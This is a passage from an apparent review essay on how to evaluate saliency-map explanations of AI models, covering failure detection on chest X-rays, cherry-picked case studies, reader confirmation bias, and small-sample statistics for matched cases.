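For the other two hypotheses, Chapagai and colleagues used a failure-detection score. It is the AUROC of a measure $s$ for ranking correct decisions above wrong ones, with ties counting half:

$$\mathrm{AUROC}_f = P(s_{\text{right}} > s_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac12 P(s_{\text{right}} = s_{\text{wrong}}).$$

Suppose two correct flags have enrichments of 1.7 and 1.5, and two wrong flags have 1.6 and 1.4. The correct flag has the higher value in three of the four pairs, so the score is 0.75. A useless measure scores 0.5, and a score below 0.5 means that wrong flags tend to have higher values than correct ones.

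The main rival to enrichment is the margin, which measures how far the network's probability $p$ lies from the threshold $t$:

$$m = \log\frac{p}{1-p} - \log\frac{t}{1-t}.$$

A second measure of confidence is how little the probability changes when the X-ray is mirrored. For the third hypothesis, Chapagai and colleagues combined the two confidence measures in a logistic regression, with and without enrichment. They fitted it on half the NIH test patients and tested it on the other half and at the two new sites. The table shows the results for flags.

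| Network and site | Margin | Enrichment | Both confidence measures | Change from adding enrichment (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, NIH | 0.646 | 0.484 | 0.646 | +0.002 (−0.001 to 0.005) |
| Convolutional, Stanford | 0.607 | 0.487 | 0.625 | −0.009 (−0.021 to 0.004) |
| Convolutional, Hanoi | 0.685 | 0.618 | 0.669 | −0.023 (−0.032 to −0.016) |
| Transformer, NIH | 0.660 | 0.524 | 0.661 | 0.000 (−0.002 to 0.002) |
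| Transformer, Stanford | 0.656 | 0.536 | 0.664 | +0.005 (0.000 to 0.010) |
| Transformer, Hanoi | 0.681 | 0.522 | 0.676 | +0.002 (−0.004 to 0.007) |

Enrichment alone was close to useless everywhere except in Hanoi with the convolutional network, and even there the margin did better. Adding enrichment to confidence never helped noticeably, and the intervals rule out a gain of more than 0.011 at any site.

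The likely reason is that wrong flags also come from patterns inside the chest. If a network mistakes a rib for a nodule, the map marks the rib, which is also in the chest. With the convolutional network, fewer than 3% of flags had maps less concentrated on the chest than an even spread would be, so the measure could detect few wrong flags.

The margin has some practical value, though it isn't a strong warning either. In Hanoi, 57% of the convolutional network's flags were wrong. Keeping only the half with the largest margins reduced this to 42%, while keeping the half with the highest enrichment reduced it to 50%. At NIH, choosing by enrichment was slightly worse than keeping every flag.

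For missed findings, by contrast, the convolutional network's maps were more concentrated on the chest than they were for correct negatives, with failure-detection scores of 0.22 to 0.35. Chapagai and colleagues interpret these as near misses, in which the network had found real evidence but not enough to reach the threshold. Enrichment improved the detection of missed findings in some cases, by up to 0.052, but only after they refitted the regression with correct answers from the new site. They argue that a hospital with such answers would do better to adjust its thresholds with them.

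### The reversal between hospitals

Adding enrichment made error detection worse in Hanoi because the regression had learned a relation from the NIH data that was reversed in Hanoi. At NIH, after adjusting for confidence, the convolutional network's flags were slightly more often wrong when their maps were more concentrated, so the regression gave enrichment a small negative weight (−0.071). In Hanoi, flags with more concentrated maps were more often correct, and the weight became +0.348 when Chapagai and colleagues refitted the regression there.

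The word "reversal" may slightly overstate this result, since the relation at NIH was weak. Enrichment alone scored 0.484 there, with an interval of 0.468 to 0.502. But results from other saliency methods support a reversal. With LIME, enrichment scored 0.411 at Stanford, clearly below 0.5, and 0.600 in Hanoi.

Much of the change probably comes from the mix of findings. Enlarged hearts tend to produce maps that are highly concentrated on the chest, while infiltrations (hazy patches in the lung) produce more diffuse ones. Suppose every enlarged-heart flag has an enrichment of 1.9 and every infiltration flag has 1.4. Enrichment then says nothing about which enlarged-heart flags are right, and nothing about which infiltration flags are right. But suppose that two hospitals have the following results:

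| | Enlarged heart (1.9) | Infiltration (1.4) | Failure-detection score of enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 40 right, 60 wrong | 60 right, 40 wrong | 0.40 |
| Hospital B | 60 right, 40 wrong | 40 right, 60 wrong | 0.60 |

At hospital B, a correct flag can be paired with a wrong one in 10,000 ways. The correct flag has the higher enrichment in 3,600 of these pairs, and 4,800 are ties. Counting each tie as half, the score is (3,600 + 2,400)/10,000, or 0.60. The relation between enrichment and correctness depends entirely on which finding is easier to get right at that hospital.

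The real data look similar. Within single findings, the convolutional network's median score was 0.51 at NIH and 0.53 in Hanoi, much closer than its overall scores of 0.484 and 0.618. Other differences between the datasets may also contribute to the overall gap. The NIH labels come from report texts, so some flags counted as wrong there are probably real findings that the reports or the text extraction missed.

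Refitting in Hanoi corrected the sign but still didn't clearly improve the detection of wrong flags. The estimated gain was 0.009, with an interval of −0.008 to 0.024.

The same thing could happen with matched cases from a regulator. If a detector's alerts about one kind of manipulation are usually right and also easy to match to the regulator's orders, agreement with the orders will seem to predict correctness overall, even if it doesn't among alerts about the same kind of manipulation. An evaluator should therefore compare right and wrong alerts about the same kind of manipulation, and shouldn't assume that a relation found in one market holds in another.

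### When the map rearranges the score

For some networks, there is a mathematical reason not to treat the map as a second opinion. The convolutional network ends with 1,024 channels, each a grid $A_k$ of 10 by 10 cells. It averages each grid over its $HW = 100$ cells, multiplies the averages by weights $w_{kc}$, and adds a constant $b_c$ to get the score for finding $c$:

$$z_c = b_c + \sum_k w_{kc}\,\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{u,v} A_k(u,v).$$

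The class activation map applies the same weights to each cell separately:

$$M_c(u,v) = \sum_k w_{kc}\,A_k(u,v).$$

Adding up all the cells of the map therefore gives the score back, apart from the two constants:

$$\sum_{u,v} M_c(u,v) = HW\,(z_c - b_c).$$

In this kind of network, the gradient that Grad-CAM averages is $w_{kc}/HW$ in every cell, so Grad-CAM is the same map with its negative values set to zero and the rest divided by 100. It contains no new measurement of the patient. If a second radiologist confirms a finding, that is some evidence that the first was right, because the second might have disagreed. The map can't provide this kind of independent check on the score, because both are computed from the same grids and weights.

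However, the score doesn't determine where the evidence lies. In a grid of four cells, maps with the values 8, 0, 0, 0 and 2, 2, 2, 2 both average 2, so both give a score of 2 above the constant, but the first is concentrated and the second is flat. Location could in principle help to detect errors, and for flags, enrichment was almost unrelated to the margin. The formula alone therefore doesn't imply that enrichment wouldn't help, which is an empirical result. Enrichment didn't help with the transformer either, which has no such averaging step.

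### Readers and other kinds of data

Chapagai and colleagues tested one summary of each map. Other summaries, such as how much saliency methods disagree about a case, might do better. They also did not ask radiologists to use the maps, and a radiologist may notice things that a measure of the map's concentration on the chest does not capture.

In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) asked 85 doctors and medical students to judge 80 chest X-rays each, with suggestions from an AI system that was right 70% of the time. Each suggestion came with a Grad-CAM map, a written explanation, both or neither. Three radiologists had rated how much correct information each explanation contained.

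Across all cases, the type of explanation made no significant difference to readers' accuracy. Maps helped or harmed readers depending on whether the map's quality fitted the correctness of the suggestion. A poor map next to a wrong suggestion helped readers notice the error, while a good map made them more likely to accept the wrong suggestion. When quality and correctness didn't fit, readers with maps were 4.9% less accurate than readers without any explanation.

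In this study, the radiologists generally gave much lower ratings to explanations of wrong suggestions, so their ratings were related to correctness. But it is hard for an explanation to contain correct information about a disease that isn't there, and the radiologists had also judged whether the suggestions were right, which a reader with a new patient doesn't know.

A study of mammograms had more favourable results. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists -- and make the error more persuasive*, Filippo Pesapane and colleagues had six radiologists read 200 examinations, and secretly shifted 30% of the AI system's recommendations by one category. When the radiologists saw the recommendation before deciding, they followed the altered advice in 36% of cases without a heatmap and in 18% with one. The effect is large, but the researchers presumably didn't alter the heatmaps,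 so these may have contradicted the altered recommendations. When a network makes a genuine mistake, the same computation produces both the mistake and the heatmap. The radiologists also read the examinations with heatmaps last, after two earlier rounds with the same images.

Saliency scores may be more useful for predicting a model's errors on text. In *Can Explanations Be Useful for Calibrating Black Box Models?*, Ye and Durrett (2021) took a language model trained to answer questions about Wikipedia passages and tested it on passages with a misleading sentence added at the end. They used LIME to score each word and added up the scores for each type of word, such as proper nouns in the question. They then trained a second classifier on 500 examples to predict whether the model's answer was right. This classifier was correct 70.3% of the time, compared with 63.6% for a version that used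 the model's confidence and the types of words but no LIME scores.

On two other collections of questions, LIME raised accuracy by only about one percentage point. The misleading sentences may have changed the scores in an unusually recognizable way. The use of 500 examples from the new kind of passage can't fully explain the difference from the X-ray study, because local answers didn't help to detect wrong flags there. It may matter more that Ye and Durrett gave their classifier many detailed features and let it learn which patterns go with mistakes. They didn't measure whether LIME picked the words that a person would have picked.

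## How case studies come to confirm the explanation

Chapagai and colleagues wrote down three hypotheses before their analysis, and the data could have contradicted all three. Much of the evidence that saliency explanations match expert reasons is weaker, because researchers show a few maps and remark that they look right. *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (2026) cites a survey that found that one in three papers relied on anecdotal evidence alone.

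### An appeal-judgment model and its three examples

Song, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential Multi-task Learning with Task Dependency for Appeal Judgment Prediction*, trained a network to predict whether a Chinese appeal court will uphold a criminal judgment. The courts had upheld the judgment in 27,584 of the 33,238 appeals in their dataset. The network takes as input the facts that the lower court established, the grounds of appeal and any new facts. An attention mechanism weights each word of the facts by comparing it with a summary of the grounds.

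Song and colleagues print these weights for three appeals to show that the model is interpretable. In the first, the appellant had reported other people's crimes, and the words "reported", "rape" and "effective evidence" have high weights. The highlighted words in the second concern penitence and handing over illegal income, and those in the third concern compensation and forgiveness. The appeal court overturned the judgment in all three cases. Song and colleagues conclude that the weights capture the information that led to the rulings.

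These examples may be typical, but the result depended on several choices that could have gone differently, and readers can't check most of them:

| Choice | Reported | Not reported |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | Three, all overturned | How the researchers chose them, and how many other maps they looked at |
| Predictions | Average accuracy | Whether the model got these three right, and whether it had trained on them |
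| Reasons for the ruling | The researchers' own reading of each case | A list of reasons that someone made without seeing the weights |
| What counts as highlighted | Darker shading for higher weights | A cut-off |
| Comparison | None | Weights for upheld judgments, or randomly chosen words |

The design also made a match likely. The new facts come from the appeal judgment itself. In a sample document that Song and colleagues print, the passage on new facts covers only the defendant's surrender, good attitude and handover of the stolen cash and clothes. The court reduced the sentence because of the surrender, so almost any highlighted word in that passage would look relevant.

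Moreover, the attention mechanism is meant to pick out facts related to the grounds of appeal. When a court overturns a judgment, it has often accepted one of those grounds, so words related to the grounds also relate to the court's reason. When a court upholds a judgment, its reason differs from the grounds. The map might highlight the compensation that the appellant paid, although the court thought it insufficient. The 27,584 upheld judgments would therefore have been a much harder test, but Song and colleagues show none of them.

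They did test what the attention mechanism contributes, by comparing the full network with a version that lacked both the mechanism and the grounds of appeal. The full version was right 86.7% of the time and the reduced version 86.5%, while always predicting "upheld" would be right 83% of the time. A score that weights upheld and overturned judgments equally fell from 73.7 to 72.5. This doesn't prove that the full network ignores the highlighted words, but a network can evidently predict these rulings almost as well without the mechanism that produces the map.

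### Choosing the cases after seeing the maps

Suppose a map matches the finding by chance in 30% of cases. A researcher who looks at 20 maps has a 96% chance of finding at least three matches, which is enough for a figure in a paper. The reader then sees only three maps, all of which match.

Case studies can come to confirm the explanation without any dishonesty. A saliency map with a few dark words in the right place makes a clearer illustration than a diffuse one, and an overturned judgment is more interesting to explain than an upheld one. Both are reasonable grounds for choosing an example, but they become a problem when a paper also uses the example as evidence.

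### Choosing the method, threshold or mapping afterwards

An evaluator can also keep the cases fixed and vary the analysis. Suppose four saliency methods are available, and each matches a given finding by chance 40% of the time, independently of the others. The probability that at least one matches is

$$1 - (1 - 0.4)^4 = 0.87.$$

With three cases, it matters a great deal when the evaluator chooses the method:

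| Choice of method | Probability that all three cases match by chance |
|---|---|
| One method, chosen in advance | 6% |
| One method for all three cases, chosen after seeing the results | 23% |
| The best method for each case, chosen after seeing the results | 66% |

Real methods often produce similar maps of the same case, so the last two figures are probably too high. However, besides choosing the method, the evaluator can vary the baseline, the layer, the cut-off for what counts as highlighted, and the mapping from the ruling to the model's inputs.

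Researchers can even vary the model. In *X-Hacking*, Sharma, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024) show how to search automatically through models of similar accuracy for one whose SHAP scores support a conclusion chosen in advance. For features whose scores can be manipulated this way, a guided search was on average three times as fast as a random one. A dataset's vulnerability depends on how much information its features share, presumably because a model can use one overlapping feature in place of another without losing accuracy.

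Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, define cherry-picking for a related kind of explanation, the counterfactual, which describes a change to the input that would have changed the decision. There are usually many counterfactuals, so the provider needs a rule for ranking them. They call an explanation cherry-picked if it isn't the one ranked highest by the rule the provider actually adopted.

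In their example, a model rejects a loan application from a 30-year-old woman with a temporary job and an income of €25,000. The model would have approved either of these applicants:

- a man with an income of €28,000, and otherwise the same details
- a woman aged 31 with a permanent job and an income of €26,000

If the rule is to change as few features as possible, it selects the first explanation, which changes two features rather than three and reveals that the decision depended on gender. A lender who would rather hide this can announce a different rule, such as the smallest distance after rescaling the features. That rule selects the second explanation, whose distance is 1.025, compared with 1.044 for the first. The choice looks respectable because distance is a standard criterion.

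Hinns and colleagues also tested whether an outside auditor could detect such selection. Even with full access to the procedure, the auditor often could not, because the ordinary variation between valid explanations was larger than the effect of cherry-picking. They conclude that constraining the procedure is better than trying to catch manipulation later. The same probably holds for saliency maps, where a cut-off chosen for its favourable result looks no different from one chosen in good faith.

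### Reading an ambiguous map in the finding's favour

An evaluator can describe the result generously even without changing the cases or the method. In the first of Song and colleagues' examples, "rape" counts as a hit because the appellant had reported a rape. If the appellant had instead been convicted of rape, the word could still have counted as a hit because it shows how serious the crime was. It is hard to think of a prominent word in a criminal judgment that couldn't be connected to the outcome somehow.

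Tables of numbers have the same problem. If a ruling describes a firm that pushed up a price, a high saliency score for price, volume or volatility can pass as a match. The evaluator needs to decide beforehand which of these would count as a mismatch.

### Why people look for cases that fit

Wason (1960), in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a rule. To discover the rule, the students proposed other sets of three numbers, and Wason told them whether each set followed it. He asked them to announce a rule only when they felt highly confident.

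The rule was that the numbers increase. Only six students found it without first announcing a wrong one. Most of the others announced something narrower, such as numbers that go up in twos, after an average of fewer than four attempts. A student with this idea might try 6, 8, 10, and Wason would say it fitted the rule. But every set that goes up in twos also increases, so these attempts could never expose the mistake. Trying 2, 4, 7 would have exposed it. Even after hearing that their rule was wrong, students proposed another set that fitted it in 16 out of 31 cases.

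Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, call this a positive test strategy. People examine cases where they expect to find something or cases where they know it occurred. Showing the weights for overturned judgments is a positive test of the second kind. It could have failed, since the map might not have marked the court's reason. But it can't show whether the map marks "compensation" because it changed the ruling or marks the word wherever it occurs. That requires appeals in which the appellant paid compensation and the court still upheld the judgment.

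Klayman and Ha don't regard positive testing as a mistake in general, because it is often the quickest way to find errors when the outcome is rare. Suppose courts overturn 170 of 1,000 judgments, and someone proposes that they do so whenever the saliency map highlights a mitigating fact. If the map highlights a mitigating fact in 170 of the appeals and courts overturn half of those judgments, then they also overturn 85 of the other 830. Checking a highlighted appeal exposes an error 50% of the time, and checking any other appeal does so about 10% of the time. In general, if a rule picks out about as many cases as have the outcome, the ratio of the first error rate to the second is about $(1-p)/p$, where $p$ is the share of cases with the outcome.

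So an evaluator could still learn a lot from positive tests alone by starting from the map instead of the outcome. The evaluator would take every appeal in which the map highlights a mitigating fact and count how many the court upheld.

Klayman and Ha also describe a variant of Wason's task in which people did much better. The experimenters called the two kinds of set "DAX" and "MED" instead of right and wrong, and people then treated each as a rule of its own and looked for examples of both. An evaluator can similarly give the rival explanation a name, such as "the map follows the grounds of appeal", and look for cases that would support it.

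Kliegr, Bahník and Fürnkranz (2018), in *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases on interpretation*, apply Wason's result to people interpreting rules that a computer has learned from data. The connection is plausible, but they note that it still needs experiments on machine learning.

### Experiments on readers

Such experiments are rare. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) found a human evaluation in 128 of 18,254 papers on explainable AI, although its keyword search may have missed some.

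In *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023) asked 22 doctors and 22 computer science students whether they would recommend various imaginary models. One task was to distinguish pneumonia from a collapsed lung on chest X-rays. The researchers told participants that each model was 97% accurate, and drew the saliency maps by hand to mark either the relevant part of the lung or an irrelevant one. Each map came with a very high or very low faithfulness score, and participants had learned what the score meant.

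The trust scale ran from −2 (reject the model) to 2 (recommend it). The table shows the average increase in trust for the X-rays. Asterisks mark differences that remained significant after correcting for the large number of tests.

| Change in the explanation | Doctors | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant region instead of irrelevant, faithful map | 1.81* | 0.23 |
| Relevant region instead of irrelevant, unfaithful map | 1.11* | 0 |
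| Faithful instead of unfaithful, relevant region | 0.82 | 0.32 |
| Faithful instead of unfaithful, irrelevant region | 0.11 | 0.09 |

The doctors' trust clearly depended on whether a map agreed with their medical knowledge. They trusted a map that marked the right place even when its score showed that it misrepresented the model. Han and colleagues conclude that the students based their trust on faithfulness instead, but none of the differences in the students' trust was significant, and the evidence comes mainly from their comments. One student used the score because they "didn't know whether what it highlighted was correct".

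Knowledge seems to matter more than profession. After Han and colleagues taught the students to tell male from female monarch butterflies, the students' trust also followed agreement. This complicates the check against expert findings, because the people best qualified to compare a map with a ruling are also the most likely to stop at that comparison.

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested whether explanations help people notice a model's mistakes. In one study, 50 people recruited online saw predictions of bird species with Grad-CAM maps and judged whether each prediction was correct. They accepted 72.4% of the correct predictions and 67.2% of the wrong ones. With photographs of more varied objects, the figures were 70.8% and 55.2%. Kim and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias. No group judged the predictions without maps, though, so it's unclear how much the maps led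 people to accept wrong predictions. The participants also weren't bird experts.

Experts can show the same tendency. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, specialists marked brief awakenings in sleep recordings. Their average trust was 7.3 in an AI system without explanations, 8.4 in their own manual scoring, and 8.8 in an AI system with explanations. One called the explanations "the confirmation for me". Another participant's results and comments together strongly suggested misplaced trust.

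The content of an explanation affects how much unwarranted trust people place in a model. *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026) found that people gave such models unjustified support when explanations were padded with components that were correct but useless for judging fairness. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) measured false trust, the share of the answers users accepted that were wrong. It was very high when a language model argued only for its answer, and lowest when users saw points for and against.

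Some readers do better, as in *Towards Self-Explainable Document Visual Question Answering with Chain-of-Explanation Predictions* (2026), where a model answered questions about scanned documents and marked where it had found the answer. Participants reliably told right answers from wrong ones, and could often work out the correct answer from the marked region alone, probably because they could read the marked text and check the answer themselves. A layperson, at least, can't do that with a shaded patch on an X-ray.

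People can also learn from a map that contradicts their expectations. In *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations*, González, Rogers and Søgaard (2021) asked participants to predict which words of a passage a model would give as its answer to a question. One model was good at the task. Another had learned only to find the last word of the question in the passage and give that as the answer.

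| Participants who predicted the model's answer | No map | Gradient | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good model | 45% | 79% | 84% |
| Model with the silly rule | 16% | 69% | 58% |

Both kinds of map helped with both models, but integrated gradients did better with the good model and plain gradients did better with the silly one. Readers can often guess a good model's answer by answering the question themselves, so the score for that model partly measures what they already believed. An evaluation that used only the good model would have ranked integrated gradients above plain gradients.

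### The defence of post-hoc explanation

Nearly all saliency maps are post-hoc explanations, meaning that they are computed for a finished model. Oh (2024) argues in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* that such explanations can produce scientific knowledge even though they only approximate the model. Scientists routinely use simplified models, and learn from them as long as they know roughly where the simplifications fail.

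Critics object that people will read their own expectations into the saliency maps. Oh replies that human experts are also prone to confirmation bias and often can't say how they reached a judgement. If bias were a reason to discard explanations of AI systems, we would have to discard expert explanations too and rely only on explicit if-then rules. The sciences have instead developed ways to manage bias while keeping the expertise. Oh adds that researchers can probe a model's internal states systematically, which they can't do with an expert's mind.

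Oh's main example is a study of pancreatic tissue from people with type 2 diabetes. Most research on the disease concentrates on beta cells, which make insulin, but the best model's maps highlighted two other cell types, nerve structures and fat cells. The researchers measured how far the fat cells were from the clusters of hormone-producing cells and found that they were closer in patients with diabetes, after adjusting for age, sex and body mass index.

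The fat-cell hypothesis is a good answer to anyone who thinks that saliency maps can only confirm what their readers already believe. But its support came from measurements of tissue, which would stand even if the map had misrepresented the model. Someone who checks a saliency map against a ruling wants to know what the model relied on, and measuring the world again doesn't settle that. The reply about human experts also holds only if the evaluator takes the kind of precautions used in the sciences. Oh acknowledges relying on a single case study and not turning the proposed limits on explanations into measurable criteria.

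### Safeguards and what they cost

The most basic precaution is to freeze the model and write down the expected features before computing any saliency map. The written plan should also specify the saliency method and its settings, the score, the cut-off, and what would count as a mismatch. Filing a dated copy with an outside party, known as preregistration, lets others compare the plan with the published result.

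A plan takes little effort to write, but it can lock in mistakes. A rule against any changes would have stopped Kuturin and colleagues from correcting their scoring code. It seems better to allow corrections and publish both results. Researchers also can't anticipate surprises in a plan, such as the source tag on the horse pictures, so they should remain free to explore, preferably on cases that they don't use for the test. Since most rulings are public, nobody can prove that the developers hadn't already looked at the maps. Having an outsider run the comparison would help, but it would require more resources.

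The people who translate the finding into features should not see the map. They need a description of the model's inputs, and ideally two of them work separately so that their rate of disagreement can be measured. This requires at least two people who understand the subject, and Namazov and colleagues' study shows how quickly the cost of legal experts adds up. Developers know the inputs best, but they are excluded because they have usually seen the maps.

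Decoy maps guard against reading a saliency map too generously. A rater receives the finding and several maps, only one of which belongs to the case, and tries to identify that map. If the real map is no easier to match to the finding than the decoys are, its apparent agreement came from the reader's interpretation. A permutation test can then give the probability that raters would choose the real map at least as often by chance.

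One of Kim and colleagues' tasks was similar. Participants saw four maps of the same photograph, each for a different predicted class, and chose the one for the correct class. For birds, they succeeded 71.2% of the time when the model's prediction was right and 26.4% when it was wrong. Guessing would give 25%. This study cost $70 for 50 participants, but qualified judges would cost far more.

For a table of numbers, the decoys can be maps from other cases, because every case has the same columns. In a text, the highlighted words can reveal the answer. If the finding mentions a rape and only one map highlights that word, the judge can match the two without any insight into the model. Decoys for text should therefore come from very similar cases or highlight other words in the same document.

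Finally, researchers can report every case they examined, or draw the cases at random by a published rule. Reporting everything takes space, may expose confidential records, usually makes the results look worse, and can be a lot of work. Song and colleagues' test set, for example, had about 3,300 appeals (a tenth of their data), which is too many to read by hand. But one reader could get through a random sample of 50 overturned and 50 upheld judgments in about 17 hours, at ten minutes each.

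## What a small number of matched cases can establish

Drawing 100 appeals at random was possible only because Chinese courts had decided more than 33,000. Most evaluators have far fewer findings. The main part of Namazov and colleagues' study covers ten judgments, and a regulator may publish only a handful of orders about the kind of misconduct a detector is meant to flag. Suppose an evaluator takes every precaution and the saliency map matches the finding in all five cases available. A map that often fails could produce the same result.

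### Intervals for an unbroken run

Let $p$ be the true match rate, meaning the share of all similar cases in which the map would match the finding. The Clopper-Pearson interval, a standard method for small samples, contains the values of $p$ that the results don't clearly contradict. When all $n$ cases match, its upper end is 100%. The probability of such a run is $p^n$, and the lower end of a 95% interval is the rate at which this probability is only 2.5%:

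$$p_{\text{low}}^{\,n} = 0.025, \qquad p_{\text{low}} = 0.025^{1/n}.$$

The table also shows two alternatives. The Wilson interval is an approximation whose lower end is $n/(n+3.84)$ when all $n$ cases match. The Bayesian interval is calculated by treating every match rate as equally likely at first, then updating on the results.

| Cases, all matching | Clopper-Pearson lower end | Wilson | Bayesian |
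|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 29% | 44% | 40% |
| 5 | 48% | 57% | 54% |
| 10 | 69% | 72% | 72% |
| 20 | 83% | 84% | 84% |

By the Clopper-Pearson interval, a map with five matches out of five might still fail in half of all cases.

The textbook 95% interval, which is the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, fails when every case matches. The standard error of an observed rate $\hat p$ is $\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, which is then zero, so the interval runs from 100% to 100% even after three cases. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) describes this problem in tests of language models. Even with 100 questions, the textbook 95% intervals in its simulations contained the true value 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals also shrink to a single point when every case matches, because every resample contains only matches.

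Bowyer and colleagues prefer the Wilson or Bayesian interval because Clopper-Pearson intervals tend to be wider than necessary. With 20 cases the choice hardly matters, but with three it moves the lower end by up to 15 percentage points. The Bayesian interval also depends on the starting assumption. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) shows that after 20 trials without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 13% if every rate was equally likely beforehand. Other starting assumptions that statisticians also regard as neutral can bring that limit much closer to zero. For a high-stakes classifier, the wider Clopper-Pearson interval seems safer.

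*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) introduces a package that reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items, a cut-off loosely based on simulations. This prevents some overconfident claims. But for a simple count of matches, a lower limit of 29% is more useful to a reader than no interval, because it makes clear how little we can conclude from three cases.

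All these intervals assume the cases are a random sample of those the claim covers. Regulators and courts choose what to pursue, so an interval based on their findings applies at best to cases that reach a finding. Kaur (2026) makes the same point about safety tests in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. Finding no harmful answers to a set of test prompts puts no limit on a model's failure rate in use unless there is reason to think the prompts resemble real use.

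### The rule of three

An evaluator may care only about how often the map fails, and want an upper limit on that rate. Let $f$ be the failure rate. The probability of $n$ cases without a failure is $(1-f)^n$, and the 95% upper limit is the rate at which this probability is 5%:

$$(1-f)^n = 0.05, \qquad n\ln(1-f) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.$$

For small $f$, $\ln(1-f)$ is close to $-f$, so the limit is approximately $3/n$. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this rule of three to surgeons who report no complications in more than 30 patients. The rule is useless for very small samples. With three cases it gives a limit of 100%, while the exact limit is 63%.

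To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 5%, an evaluator needs $0.95^n \leq 0.05$, which requires 59 cases without a failure. If one case fails, the evaluator needs 93 cases in total. Showing that the rate is below 1% requires 299 cases without a failure. These bounds are one-sided, with the whole 5% risk of error on one side. Splitting the risk into 2.5% on each side, as in the table above, would raise the first number from 59 to 72.

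The upper limit is a cautious estimate of an error rate, but using it in a further calculation can understate a risk. Winkler and colleagues describe Casey, the newborn daughter of one of them, who was the first baby to test positive for a rare metabolic disorder after about 13,000 correct negative results. The rule of three puts the test's false-positive rate at up to 3 in 13,000. With that rate, the probability that Casey had the disorder is about 2%, compared with about 5% using their best estimate of the false-positive rate, 1 in 14,000.

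After 59 matches, an evaluator who assumes that harmless mismatches occur 5% of the time will too easily dismiss a mismatch in the next case.

The rule of three also assumes that the evaluator fixed the number of cases in advance. An evaluator with few cases may be tempted to add them one at a time and stop when the result looks good, which makes false positives more likely. Suppose a map matches only by chance, half the time, and the evaluator has 20 cases. If the evaluator tests for significance at the 5% level only after examining all 20, the map needs at least 15 matches, which happens by chance 2.1% of the time. If the evaluator tests after every case and stops at the first significant result, the false positive rate rises to 9.9%.

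*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that lets a developer stop testing at any point. The developer wants an upper limit on the probability that an AI system's next output contains a kind of failure that hasn't appeared yet. A simplified version for matched cases can be explained as a bet. A gambler starts with one dollar and bets against the claim that the map fails at least 5% of the time. Each match multiplies the gambler's money by $1 + 0.05\lambda$ and each mismatch multiplies it by $1 - 0.95\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the size of the bet, between 0 and 1.

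If the claim is true, the gambler can't expect to gain, and the probability of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20. So reaching $20 at any point is evidence against the claim at the 95% level. With $\lambda = 1$, this takes 62 matches in a row, only three more than the fixed test, but the gambler loses 95% of the money on a single mismatch. With $\lambda = 0.5$, it takes 122 matches in a row, and a mismatch loses a little under half. Li and colleagues average over many bet sizes to avoid choosing a single one. They also average over starting times, because the probability they are estimating falls as the developer sees more kinds of failure.

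### A strict rule can matter more than a long run

The calculations so far have not examined what counts as a match. In the earlier example with 20 columns, a random map has an 81% chance of passing a loose rule that requires one shared column, and about a one-in-three chance of passing it five times out of five. It has only about a 7% chance of passing a strict rule that requires three shared columns.

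The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a result favours one hypothesis over another. It is the probability of the result under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second. If a useful explanation passes the rule with probability $q$ and a random map with probability $r$, the ratio for $k$ matches in $n$ cases is

$$\left(\frac{q}{r}\right)^{k}\left(\frac{1-q}{1-r}\right)^{n-k}.$$

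Suppose a useful explanation passes the loose rule 95% of the time but the strict rule only half the time:

| | Loose rule, 5 of 5 | Strict rule, 3 of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Each match multiplies the odds by | 1.18 | 6.9 |
| Each mismatch multiplies the odds by | 0.26 | 0.54 |
| Likelihood ratio for the whole result | 2.3 | 95 |
| Probability that a random map does at least as well | 34% | 0.3% |

Three matches out of five under the strict rule are much stronger evidence that the explanation is useful than five out of five under the loose rule. Someone who initially gave the explanation a 20% chance of being useful should raise this to 96% after the strict result, but only to 36% after the loose one. Under the loose rule, it would take 28 matches in a row to match the strict result's likelihood ratio of 95. Four out of five under the loose rule is evidence that the map is random, because that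 result is half as likely from a useful map as from a random one.

The result depends heavily on the rival hypothesis. If an edge filter or another model-blind control passed the strict rule 40% of the time, the ratio for three passes in five cases would drop from 95 to 1.4. The evaluator should therefore measure how often the best control passes on the same cases.

The pass rates for a useful explanation are also assumptions here. For safety tests, Kaur recommends measuring the equivalent rate with a positive control, a reference model known to have the dangerous capability. For saliency, the control would be a model trained so that its developers know which features it uses. They could then count how often the method's maps pass the rule when the finding names those features.

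Kaur's figures for red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do something harmful, show why both rates matter. Suppose a campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. One failure then multiplies the odds that the model is safe by nine. If the campaign instead succeeds against 85% of safe models, even five failures multiply the odds by less than eight. If both rates are 90%, a failure doesn't change the odds.

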